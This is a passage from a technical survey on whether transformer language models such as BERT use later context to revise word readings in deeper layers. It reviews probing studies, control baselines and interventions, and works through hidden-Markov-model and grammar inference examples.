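Tenney and colleagues tracked the probes' labels through individual sentences in the 12-layer BERT-base, because averages cannot show a label being revised. Each probe could use all layers up to a given point. The researchers' conference poster gives the layers at which the labels changed in the two main examples.

One example is the "toronto" sentence from the previous section, which continues "in the playoffs with six hits". By layer 2 or 3, the probes identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked. Its entity label changed from a place to an organization between layers 3 and 7. That change could have come from "smoked" or from the later words "playoffs" and "hits", which suggest baseball. The researchers did not test this by removing either set of words.

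The other sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". The probes first labeled "today" as a common noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed to organization in layers 4 and 5. Between layers 6 and 9, the probes began to label the phrase "china today" as the agent of "blacked out". Tenney and colleagues describe this as the model reinterpreting "china today" as the name of a TV network.

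This is a better example of the influence of later words, since "blacked out" follows the phrase. But "China" comes before "today", and the two words together might be enough to suggest a name. The sentence also makes sense if the country blacked out an interview on that day, in which case the first labels were right and the model replaced them with wrong ones. Capital letters would help a human reader here, but this version of BERT ignores them. It therefore isn't clear that later words changed the labels or that the change was a correction.

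If we take both sentences as examples of revision based on later words, they only modestly support the expectation. The two labels of "today" had changed by layer 5 of 12. The entity label of "toronto" did not change until layer 7, just inside the upper half of the stack, and the new role for "china today" appeared in layers 6 to 9.

Two sentences are too few to settle the matter in any case. The researchers searched for sentences in which the probes' predictions wavered over more than one label, then chose these two for the paper and four more for an appendix. This is a sensible way to find out whether labels ever change between layers, but it cannot show how often they change or at what depth they usually do. It also provides no matching sentences in which the deciding words come first.

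The Dutch study contains simpler examples, in which the word comes first in its phrase. *Reeds* ("already") opens the phrase "already at the beginning of the 20th century", so every other word that could help comes after it. De Vries and colleagues use it to illustrate mistakes that the multilingual model typically corrects in its first layer. *Federale*, in "Federal Government", also comes first, and the probes on the Dutch model labeled it a proper noun at first but corrected this in later layers. These are again selected cases, and no one tested whether the following words caused the corrections. Still, *Reeds* suggests that a model can use later words almost immediately.

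### Distance and direction

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much each input token contributes to each vector inside BERT-base. Their method uses gradients, which show how much a vector changes when an input changes slightly. The contribution of input token $i$ to the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$ is

$$c_{i,j}^{\,l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^{\,l} / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^{\,l} / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

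where $x_i$ is the input vector of token $i$ and $e_j^{\,l}$ is the vector at position $j$. Dividing by the sum over all tokens $k$ makes the contributions add up to 1.

Across 408 passages averaging 58 tokens, a token's own input typically accounted for 31% of its vector after layer 1, and context supplied the rest. The token's own share fell to 14% by layer 6 and 11% by layer 12. Immediate neighbors contributed more in the first layers, while tokens more than ten positions away contributed more in the deeper layers. But the nearest tokens still contributed the most in the first, middle and last layers.

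This supports a distance-based version of the expectation and agrees with the explanation Peters and colleagues gave in 2018. It is not evidence about direction, because Brunner and colleagues averaged the left and right neighbors at each distance before comparing layers. If the word that decides a revision tends to be far away, the revision may happen in a later layer for that reason alone.

The most direct evidence that later words enter the computation at deeper layers comes from *Telling BERT's full story* (2020), which recorded how much attention BERT's heads pay to each relative position. In the first layers, the heads drew more on earlier tokens than on later ones, and three heads in layer 2 paid almost no attention to later tokens. The balance soon reversed, and in the later layers most heads drew mainly on later positions. The pattern was the same regardless of language. The paper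 compares it to people processing language from left to right.

There are good reasons to doubt that attention weights measure the use of context, so this apparent shift toward later text may not support the expectation, even though it fits. BERT's input contains separator tokens that mark where a passage ends, and *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to them. Changing the attention to a separator made little difference to BERT's output, which suggests that heads attend to separators when their usual function doesn't apply. The final separator is to the right of every word, so attention to it could account for part of the shift.

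Brunner and colleagues showed more generally that when a text has more tokens than an attention head's vectors have dimensions (64 in BERT-base), different sets of attention weights can produce exactly the same output. When they removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, the middle-layer peak in attention to separators disappeared. A reversal in the raw weights may therefore shrink or vanish once we count only the attention that affects the output.

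The heads that specialize in immediate neighbors don't fit the left-to-right picture either. *What Does BERT Look At?* found five heads that put more than half of their attention on the next token, in layers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, and four that did the same for the previous token, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8. The next-token heads are therefore in earlier layers on average (2.8, against 5.3 for the previous-token heads). This comparison holds distance equal, but nine heads are too few to support a strong claim about the whole model.

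Another experiment by Brunner and colleagues comes closest to a fair test of the depth at which left and right context reach a word's vector. They trained probes on each layer to recover neighboring input tokens from a word's vector, for neighbors one, two and three positions away on either side. Results differed between left and right neighbors, and they interpreted this as a sign that BERT treats the two sides differently even though its training task uses both. But recovery generally became harder with depth and distance. If information about the next few words reached a vector only in the upper layers, recovery should have improved in those layers.

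This concerns only the identity of the neighboring word. A probe could recover the later word "muddy" from the vector at "bank" at layer 1, even if the model didn't use it to identify the riverside sense of "bank" until layer 8.

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, probed for grammar and meaning instead. They used five-word sentences, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", and tested what each word's vector reveals about the other words, such as whether the vector for "lawyer" shows if the object is singular or plural, or if it is alive. They balanced the sentences so that a word's context-free vector gave no clue about its neighbors.

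BERT's vectors contained strong information about the object's number and animacy at every position, including the words before it. Probes of GPT, a causal model, were at chance on the words before the object, because its mask blocks information from later words. The subject and object are three positions apart, which allows a rough comparison at equal distance. BERT's information about the subject was somewhat weaker at the object, while its information about the object remained strong across the sentence, so later words were at no obvious disadvantage by the end of the stack. These results come from the final layer, and Klafka and Ettinger found the same overall pattern one layer below it, so the results don't show at which layer the information from later words arrived.

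Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, gave BERT sentences one word at a time, reran the model from scratch after each addition, and measured how far each new word moved the final-layer vectors of the earlier words. For sentences like "The professor noticed that the grant gained more attention", the first word after a given word moved its vector by an average cosine distance of 0.39, the second by 0.10, and the seventh by 0.02. Some of the first shift may come from the word no longer being the last one in the text.

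These figures, too, are for the last layer only. But if most of the influence of later text comes from the next word, and nearby words contribute mainly in the early layers, then much of that influence probably arrives early. Distant words to the right could well take effect in later layers, as distant words to the left would.

None of these studies shows that information from later words reaches a token at a higher layer than information from earlier words at the same distance. The attention patterns in *Telling BERT's full story* suggest that it might, but the neighbor-recovery experiment and the heads that attend to the next token suggest that simple information from later words is available in early layers. The question remained open for revision itself, because none of these studies placed the same deciding word at equal distances before and after an ambiguous word and compared the layers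 at which the ambiguous word's meaning became readable.

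## Does the layer where a probe works best show where a quantity is computed?

The layer where a probe works best usually isn't enough to show where a quantity is computed. Suppose that probes for some fact about a word score highest at layer 9 of 12. The model may first compute the fact there, or it may have computed the fact much earlier and hold it at layer 9 in the form that is easiest to read. The peak might also mark the layers where the fact affects the output, or the probe might be detecting something else that usually accompanies the fact. A late peak therefore supports the expectation that computations about earlier text happen in late layers only if we can rule out the other explanations.

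### Computed, readable and used

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) separated several of these meanings in a single task. They gave the 12-layer BERT sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", with the verb masked, and checked whether it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". To choose correctly, BERT needs the information that "boy" is singular.

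Probes could read a noun's grammatical number from its own vector at every layer, including layer 0, because "boy" and "boys" are different words. The flat curve for nouns therefore doesn't show where the model computes anything. At the masked verb, layer 0 contained no information about number. The information grew over the first 7 layers, until the probe could recover almost all of it, and this rise does show when the model computes number at that position.

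To find out where BERT uses the information, Lasri and colleagues erased it. They trained a linear probe with weights $\theta$, removed the direction it relied on from each vector $r$,

$$r' = \left(I - \frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}}\right) r$$

and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the number. Erasing it at the noun hurt BERT's choice of verb only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the masked verb hurt only after layer 9. In the top layers, then, the noun's number is still perfectly readable at the noun, but BERT no longer needs it there.

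Even the transfer of information from the noun to the verb does not happen in a single layer, since blocking attention in any one layer made almost no difference. Blocking the verb's attention to the noun in layers 6 to 10 lowered accuracy by about 10%. Stopping every word from attending to the noun in layers 2 to 8 lowered it by up to 40%, so much of the information evidently reaches the verb through other words.

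Probe accuracy can show how easily a quantity can be read from each layer without showing where it is computed. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes on 25 models to predict a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Accuracy was highest in the first layers and then fell, in one encoder from 0.9 to 0.3. The early layers hold the word's identity in a form that a linear probe can easily use, but they don't have to compute it, because the word is given to them as input.

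### When the probe reads something else

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) used Latin sermons by Augustine in which an expert had marked passages that echo each other rhetorically. Probes ranked other passages in a sermon by how well they paired with a given one. On a small Llama model, the score rose from about 0.73 in the lowest layers to 0.93 or 0.94 around layers 8 and 9, halfway up the model, where a perfect score is 1. This rise may mostly show how well each layer represents position, rather than where the model recognizes rhetorical parallels. Parallel passages tend to be close together, and ranking passages by distance alone scored 0.98.

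A similar problem can make a quantity appear too early. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4. On negated versions of those statements, the same probes got the answers backwards in layers 4 to 10. They classified both kinds correctly only in the middle layers, so the signal they detected at layer 4 matched the truth only for statements without negation.

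### Checking a probe against baselines

A control task estimates how much of a probe's score comes from its ability to memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random tag and trained a second probe to predict those tags. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to memorize them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. The table shows results for linear part-of-speech probes on ELMo, with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors as another baseline.

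| Vectors | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes are most accurate on ELMo's layer 1 but most selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes do well on layer 1 partly because the word's identity is easier to recover there. Probes on the untrained network come within a point of the best layer's accuracy, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of what ELMo learned.

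Control tasks have limits too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. A control also needs to test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that shortcut was a vector's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed that control.

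Layer 0 makes another useful baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compared a probe that receives the vectors from layers 0 and $l$ with one that receives only layer 0:

$$\mathrm{Perf}\big([h^{0};\,h^{l}]\big) - \mathrm{Perf}\big([h^{0};\,\mathbf{0}]\big)$$

Ordinary probes suggested that RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, loses part-of-speech information in its later layers. The new measure showed that the lost information is mostly what was already available from the word itself. The part that depends on context lasts until much later layers, and the late-layer expectation is about this contextual part.

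Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, generalizes the idea by placing each score between a floor, the score that simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, the best score possible with the full input. One example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the moves of a board game in which discs change color. A published linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, while a classifier that knew who had placed each disc but ignored color changes reached 0.80. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, a linear probe reached 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which is much better evidence that the model tracks the board.

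The ceiling on a probe's score, meaning the highest score the available information allows, matters when the deciding word can come before or after the word it affects. If the later words are weaker clues, probe scores will be lower at every layer even if the model uses those words just as early. Garg found a similar effect in small transformers that combined the results of simulated studies. On noisier data, the probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the models recovered about the same share of what was available.

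Comparisons between tasks also need to use examples that span similar distances. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, grouped examples by the number of tokens they span. In every group, grammatical links had a lower expected layer than named entities. But if the links in a dataset span nine or more tokens and the names only three to five, the links appear to come later. By varying the mix of span lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

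A researcher can also train a probe on one layer and test it on another. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), this worked well for numbers in a small Llama model, which suggests that the format of numbers barely changes with depth. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), the probes for a model's preferences fell into two groups, layers 2 to 17 and layers 29 to 59, and transferred poorly between them. For such quantities, a probe trained on late layers could fail on early layers even if the early layers hold the same information in another format.

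### What interventions add

None of these baselines shows whether the model uses what the probe reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with activation patching in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes. The model has a vector for each image patch and a summary vector from which it produces the answer.

In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the vectors of individual shapes. But when Huang and Chang copied one of these vectors from an image with two shapes into an image with one, the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from those vectors with over 90% accuracy, but copying them didn't change the answer. Probe accuracy on the summary vector passed 90% by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only near the end. This may be because attention is still writing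 to the summary vector in the middle layers and overwrites the copied count. So if copying a vector at some layer has no effect, that is weak evidence that the information there is useless.

Language models show similar mismatches. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

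### Accurate probes that cannot steer the model

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) traced one such mismatch to the way researchers fit the probe. They needed a task where the right response to any intervention is known exactly, so they used a random process called Mess3. It has three hidden states, each with its own symbol, and an observer sees only the symbols. At every step, the process stays in its current state with probability 90% or moves to each of the other two with probability 5%, and then emits the new state's symbol 85% of the time.

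Someone who starts with no idea of the state and sees an A should assign 85% probability to state A and 67% to seeing another A next. The belief about the state determines the right prediction. If we edit a model's vectors to represent an 85% belief in state B, the model should predict B with probability 67%.

Emneby and colleagues ran a four-layer transformer, which other researchers had trained on Mess3, on every sequence of one to eight symbols. They read the beliefs from its final vectors with two kinds of linear probe. Ordinary least squares minimizes only the reading error, while ridge regression also penalizes large weights. They compared these probes with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which looks directly for directions that change the output as intended. They repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B with people's birth years, swapping the part of the vector along a given direction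 between two people and checking whether the predicted decade changed to match.

| Model and method | Reading error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3, ordinary | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
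| Llama, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On Mess3, the ordinary probe's reading error was about 40 times smaller than the ridge probe's, but its intervention error was about 110 times larger. On Llama, intervening with the ordinary probe did not reduce the error, while intervening with the ridge probe roughly halved it.

The explanation lies in the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction $v$ in the vectors:

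$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^{2} + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the direction and the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along the direction, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength, which is zero for an ordinary probe. Suppose the model uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, but doesn't use a nearly constant direction with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. An ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so it points almost entirely along the unused direction. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1.

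Testing on new data doesn't reliably catch the problem. It did on Llama, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But on held-out Mess3 sequences, the ordinary probe still read the beliefs about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, even though it could not steer the model.

So a layer curve made with ordinary probes may follow directions that the model does not use. Someone who had tried only the ordinary probe might also have wrongly concluded that the transformer does not use these beliefs. Ridge regression is not guaranteed to fix these problems. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that made interventions work best, and they tested only one large language model. Their theory also covers probes for continuous quantities, whereas most of the BERT studies used probes that choose among categories.

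### Two peaks for the same relation

Reporting only the layer where a probe works best can hide much of how its accuracy varies across layers. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave Llama models short texts such as "A church and organ" and trained probes to predict whether the two things are related. Other probes predicted whether an object belongs in a scene, whether an animal eats a food, and whether an analogy between four things is valid.

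In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, the probes for relations between two things did best around layers 8 to 12. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probe performance peaked twice in all four tests, at layers 12 to 16 (15% to 20% of the way up) and layers 25 to 33 (31% to 41%), with a clear dip between them. The peaks were most distinct when the probes read what the attention and feed-forward steps added to the residual stream.

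Bogdan tentatively suggests that the model either processes local meaning first and wider context later, or returns to the local relation once it has gathered more context. A result from a single large model, without interventions, isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a study that reported only the higher peak could place the relation at 15% or at 40%, depending on a small difference in accuracy.

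### A matched test of earlier and later cues

The following experiment is a new proposal, not a published study. It uses nouns such as "sheep" and "deer", which have the same singular and plural form, so only "was" or "were" shows the number.

| Position of the verb | Text |
|---|---|
| Before the noun | "Were the sheep hungry? Was the deer calm? After the farmer fed the sheep," |
| After the noun | "The sheep there were hungry. The deer there was calm. After the farmer fed the sheep," |

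In both texts, each verb is two words away from its noun, and "they" is a better continuation than "it". Each text has a partner with "was" and "were" swapped, where "it" is better. Half of the texts should end with "the deer", so that the first verb doesn't always determine the answer. To match difficulty, we would keep only items where the model gives the right pronoun a higher probability than the wrong one with the verbs in both orders.

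In an encoder, we would probe the first "sheep" at every layer. The training sentences should use nouns with a visible plural and verbs that have the same form in the singular and plural, such as "The dogs could sleep", so that the probe cannot learn to detect "were" instead. For each order, we would record the first layer at which the probe reliably classifies "sheep" as singular or plural.

For patching, we would extend the encoder's text with a masked pronoun and "slept". We would copy in the vector at the first "sheep" from the partner text, one layer at a time, and see at which layers this changes the preferred pronoun. Doing the same with the vector at its verb should show by which layer the number has passed from the verb to other positions. If copying the "sheep" vector never changes the pronoun, the model is probably getting the number directly from the verb, and the probe's curve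 is little evidence of how the model uses it.

In a causal model, we would instead probe and patch the final comma, where the model predicts the pronoun and can attend to the whole text in both orders. We could still miss a delay if the model connects "sheep" with its verb at layer 5 in one order and layer 10 in the other, but brings the result to the comma at layer 20 in both. To check, we could block attention between the noun and its verb from a given layer upward, and find the layer beyond which blocking no longer hurts the prediction.

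The texts with the verb first are questions, so a second set with statement openings such as "In the barn were the sheep" should test whether the question form affects the results. If computations about earlier text come in late layers, putting the verb after the noun should move both the probing and the patching results to clearly higher layers, across many nouns and several models. If only the probing results move, the later verb may just leave the noun's number in a form that is harder for a probe to read.

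## Where does inference about earlier states appear when the right answer is known?

In ordinary text, nobody can say exactly how much the word "muddy" should change a reader's estimate of which kind of bank a sentence refers to. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating artificial sequences from known probabilistic rules. They can then calculate the correct belief about every hidden part of a sequence, with or without the later symbols, and look for that belief in each layer of a trained model.

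These experiments give little support to the idea that inference about earlier states happens in late layers, though few of them test it directly. Encoders trained on artificial sentences combine information from both sides of a word, and much of this happens in the lower layers. The clearest examples of a second pass that revises the reading of earlier text come from networks that researchers built by hand. Studies of causal models have mostly looked for beliefs about the current state, not revised beliefs about earlier ones.

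### Filtering and smoothing

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process that moves among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The next state depends only on the current state, and each symbol depends only on the state that emits it.

Suppose an HMM has two states, A and B, and is equally likely to start in either. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. State A emits the letter a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, and state B does the reverse. We observe a, b, b and want to know the first state.

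*Filtering* estimates a state from the observations up to that time. After the first letter, the filtered probability that the first state was A is 0.80. *Smoothing* also uses later observations, which here lower the probability to about 0.44.

The calculation uses two passes. The forward pass goes from left to right and produces the filtered estimates:

$$F_t(s) \;\propto\; E(s, o_t)\sum_r F_{t-1}(r)\,T(r,s)$$

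Here $F_t(s)$ is the filtered probability of state $s$ at step $t$, $T(r,s)$ is the probability of moving from state $r$ to state $s$, and $E(s,o_t)$ is the probability that state $s$ emits the observed letter $o_t$. The sign $\propto$ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The backward pass starts at the end and works out how probable the remaining letters would be from each state:

$$R_t(s) = \sum_r T(s,r)\,E(r,o_{t+1})\,R_{t+1}(r)$$

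At the last step no letters remain, so $R$ is 1 for both states. Multiplying $F_t(s)$ by $R_t(s)$ and rescaling gives the smoothed estimate.

| | Step 1 (a) | Step 2 (b) | Step 3 (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered probability of A | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Probability of the remaining letters from A | 0.106 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Probability of the remaining letters from B | 0.538 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Smoothed probability of A | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

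For the first step, the smoothed probability is 0.80 × 0.106 / (0.80 × 0.106 + 0.20 × 0.538) = 0.44. This HMM rarely switches states, so the two b's suggest that it may have been in state B all along and that the a was one of that state's less common outputs.

Predicting the next letter needs only the filtered estimate of the current state. State A has probability 0.16 at step 3 and therefore 0.23 at step 4, so the next letter is b with probability 0.66. The first state can influence the fourth letter only through the third state, and the calculation does not use the value 0.44. Next-token training therefore does not directly reward a causal model for computing it.

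Filling in a missing letter, by contrast, requires combining evidence from both sides. If we see "a", a gap and then "b", the missing letter is "a" with probability 0.64 given only the first letter. The final "b" is equally strong evidence against "a", so the right answer is 0.50. Encoders such as BERT learn from tasks of this kind, so they are the more natural place to look for smoothing.

### Does one pass have to wait for the other?

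In a hidden Markov model (HMM), inference about earlier states doesn't have to come in later layers. The forward and backward equations don't use each other's results, so an encoder could run both passes in the same layers and multiply the results at the end.

It is even possible to get the smoothed estimate in a single pass from left to right, by keeping track of the first state and the current state together. After a, b, b, their joint probabilities are:

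| | Third state is A | Third state is B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state was A | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| First state was B | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Each new letter updates these four numbers the same way it updates a filtered estimate. The row totals are the smoothed probabilities of the first state, and the column totals are the filtered probabilities of the third. This takes more memory than filtering because we store four numbers instead of two.

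The smoothed estimate of the first state is also a filtered estimate in a larger HMM whose hidden state also records the first state. Language may be closer to this larger HMM. A text that mentions a bank may well return to it, so a model that predicts the next word has some reason to keep updating its interpretation of "bank". This takes more memory, but it does not require a second pass in higher layers.

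### Inside and outside probabilities

The order of the passes is stricter when the hidden structure is a tree whose shape is unknown. A probabilistic context-free grammar generates a sentence by repeatedly replacing a symbol with two others (such as "sentence" with "noun phrase" and "verb phrase"), or with a word, according to fixed probabilities. The reader sees only the words and has to infer the replacements, which form the tree.

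The standard method considers every stretch of words, from word $i$ to word $j$, and every symbol $X$ that could have produced it. The *inside* probability $\alpha(X,i,j)$ is the probability that $X$ generates exactly those words. It builds up from shorter stretches to longer ones:

$$\alpha(X,i,j)=\sum_{Y,Z}\sum_{k=i}^{j-1} P(X\to YZ)\;\alpha(Y,i,k)\;\alpha(Z,k+1,j)$$

The *outside* probability $\beta$ covers the rest of the sentence, and it works down from longer stretches to shorter ones. If $Y$ is the left half of a larger phrase $X$, that phrase contributes terms of the form

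$$P(X\to YZ)\;\beta(X,i,k)\;\alpha(Z,j+1,k)$$

to $\beta(Y,i,j)$, with matching terms for when $Y$ is the right half. Multiplying $\alpha$ by $\beta$ and dividing by the probability of the sentence gives the probability that $X$ covers the stretch, given all the words. Because the outside formula contains $\alpha$, the outside pass needs results from the inside pass.

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, designed an encoder that carries out this method for sentences of up to $L$ words in $2L-1$ layers. Roughly the first $L$ layers compute inside probabilities, and the rest compute outside probabilities. A 25-word sentence would take 49 layers, and words outside a phrase would start to affect how the phrase is read only in the upper half of the layers.

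This is a real case of revision in late layers, but the outside pass, which comes late, has no special connection with later text. It brings in words that come after a phrase at the start of a sentence and words that come before a phrase at the end.

The design is also far too wide to describe a real model. With an English grammar of 1,600 symbols, it needs 1,600 attention heads per layer and vectors of about 80,000 numbers, compared with 12 heads and 768 numbers in BERT. Zhao and colleagues found an approximate version with 15 heads and vectors of about 1,300 numbers for a 25-word sentence, but it would still need 51 layers. It scored 71% at recovering parse trees, compared with 79% for the exact method.

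### What encoders trained on a grammar contain

Zhao and colleagues also proved that the inside-outside method gives the best possible predictions of masked words when the text comes from such a grammar. Training on masked words therefore rewards an encoder for approximating the method. To test whether encoders learn to do so, they trained encoders of different depths on artificial sentences from the English grammar. They then used probes to test whether parse trees and the whole-sentence probabilities of phrases could be recovered from the encoders' vectors for real English sentences. Of the quantities in the experiment, these probabilities are the most like a smoothed estimate, because they depend on words both before and after the phrase.

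| Layers in the model | Perplexity on new artificial text (lower is better) | Parse-tree score at the best layer (%) | Correlation with true probabilities of 10-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.6 | 64.9 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 105.8 | 70.2 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 104.6 | 70.3 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 106.7 | 71.3 | 0.77 |

The three-layer model is almost as good as the 12-layer one on every measure. The hand-built design would need 19 layers for a ten-word sentence, so these encoders must have learned a much shallower approximation.

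Layer-by-layer results for the 12-layer model also point to early computation. A linear probe predicted how the depth of the parse tree changes from word to word. Its accuracy was 61% at layer 0, 76% after layer 1 and 79% after layer 2, and it peaked at 80% around layer 6. So 93% of the improvement came by layer 2. The accuracy of a control probe on random labels fell over the same layers, so the rise is unlikely to come from memorizing words.

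The main experiments on phrase probabilities compared only layer 0 with the last layer. The last layer did much better, as expected if the encoder uses context. But Zhao and colleagues did not probe for inside and outside probabilities separately, so their results can't show whether one forms before the other. The late outside pass comes from their design, and they did not find it in a trained model.

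### Messages up and down a tree

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, studied a simpler kind of tree, in which every symbol produces exactly two others. Four rounds of this turn one root symbol into a sequence of 16 visible symbols, each with four possible values. Each pair of symbols produced together has only one possible parent, so someone who knows the rules can work back from the full sequence to the root.

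*Belief propagation* is the exact method for inferring a single missing visible symbol. In the upward pass, each node receives a message that summarizes the evidence below it. In the downward pass, it receives one that summarizes the evidence from the rest of the tree. If each step up or down takes one layer, a tree with $\ell$ levels needs $2\ell$ layers, so this four-level tree needs eight.

Yet a trained encoder with four layers and one attention head per layer filled in missing symbols with probabilities close to the exact ones. To show how this is possible, Garnier-Brun and colleagues designed a network by hand that does the whole calculation in $\ell$ layers, without having to send evidence up to the root and back down. At the missing symbol's position, the network keeps a table with an entry for every combination of the symbol's value and an ancestor's value, and each layer moves the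 table up to the next ancestor. Once the table reaches the root, adding up its entries gives the probability of each value of the missing symbol. Like tracking the first and third states together, this method needs more memory, storing 16 numbers instead of four.

The researchers then trained separate probes for each layer of the encoder and each level of the tree. After layer 1, a symbol's vector contained good information about its parent. After layer 2, it also contained good information about its grandparent, and so on up the tree. At each layer, the probes were less accurate for ancestors more levels up than the layer's number. The attention patterns followed a similar order, covering close neighbors in early layers and larger blocks in later ones.

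This is good evidence that wider context arrives in higher layers, but it suggests that information from later text does not need more layers to arrive than information from earlier text. To identify its parent, the left symbol of a pair needs the symbol after it, and the right symbol needs the one before it. The same probe covered all positions. If information from later symbols took an extra layer to arrive, the probe should have struggled after layer 1 on the left symbols, which are half of the positions. Garnier-Brun and colleagues did not report left and right symbols separately, so this is only an indirect test of direction. It does, however, compare earlier and later context at equal distances, on data where the right answer is known.

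Their probes covered only the upward half of the calculation, not the downward messages, and they caution that the hand-built network does not exactly describe what the trained one does. Layers also do not correspond strictly to levels, since a three-layer encoder identified the root about as well as a four-layer one.

### A downward pass in a causal model

Trained causal models can develop an upward pass followed by a downward one. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer causal models to predict the next symbol in sequences from similar trees. The sequences came from two artificial languages that share the tree's upper rules but use different lower ones.

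The exact calculation first goes up the tree from the observed symbols, then down toward the next symbol. For a tree with $L$ levels this takes $2L-1$ steps, or seven for the four-level trees in the study. When the shape of the tree is fixed, a shorter method takes $L+1$ steps by doing the whole downward pass in the last step.

The two methods differ in where the model should represent the upper part of the tree, which translated sentences share. A model using the full method should represent translations most similarly in its middle layers, and one using the shortcut should do so just before the end. Doshi and colleagues found both patterns, depending on the amount of training data and on how often the two languages appeared in the same sentence. When they mixed a tenth of the relevant parts of sentences between languages, the models consistently matched the full method. They also predicted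 the messages at each step from the vectors in each layer of a trained model, and found that the steps appeared in roughly the expected order across layers.

So training can produce a downward pass in later layers. However, these downward messages describe the ancestors of the next symbol, which the model has not yet seen. They help predict that symbol and do not revise the model's interpretation of earlier symbols.

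Deeper models spread the same steps across all their layers, so each step came at a higher layer number in larger models, as with the tasks in BERT.

### Beliefs about the current state

Most work on HMMs and transformers concerns filtering. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small causal models on HMM sequences and looked for the *belief state*, the filtered probabilities of all possible current states. For an HMM with three states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state.

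One of the processes Shai and colleagues studied was Mess3, a three-state process that Emneby and colleagues later used to compare probes. Its possible belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. A linear regression on the vectors after the last layer recovered this fractal closely, even on sequences not used to fit the regression. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the recovered pattern collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the regression was not simply reproducing the shape of the beliefs it was fitted to.

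The result was different for the other process, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can have 36 different belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next bit. The regression could not recover the belief states properly from any single layer, but it could when Shai and colleagues joined the vectors from all layers.

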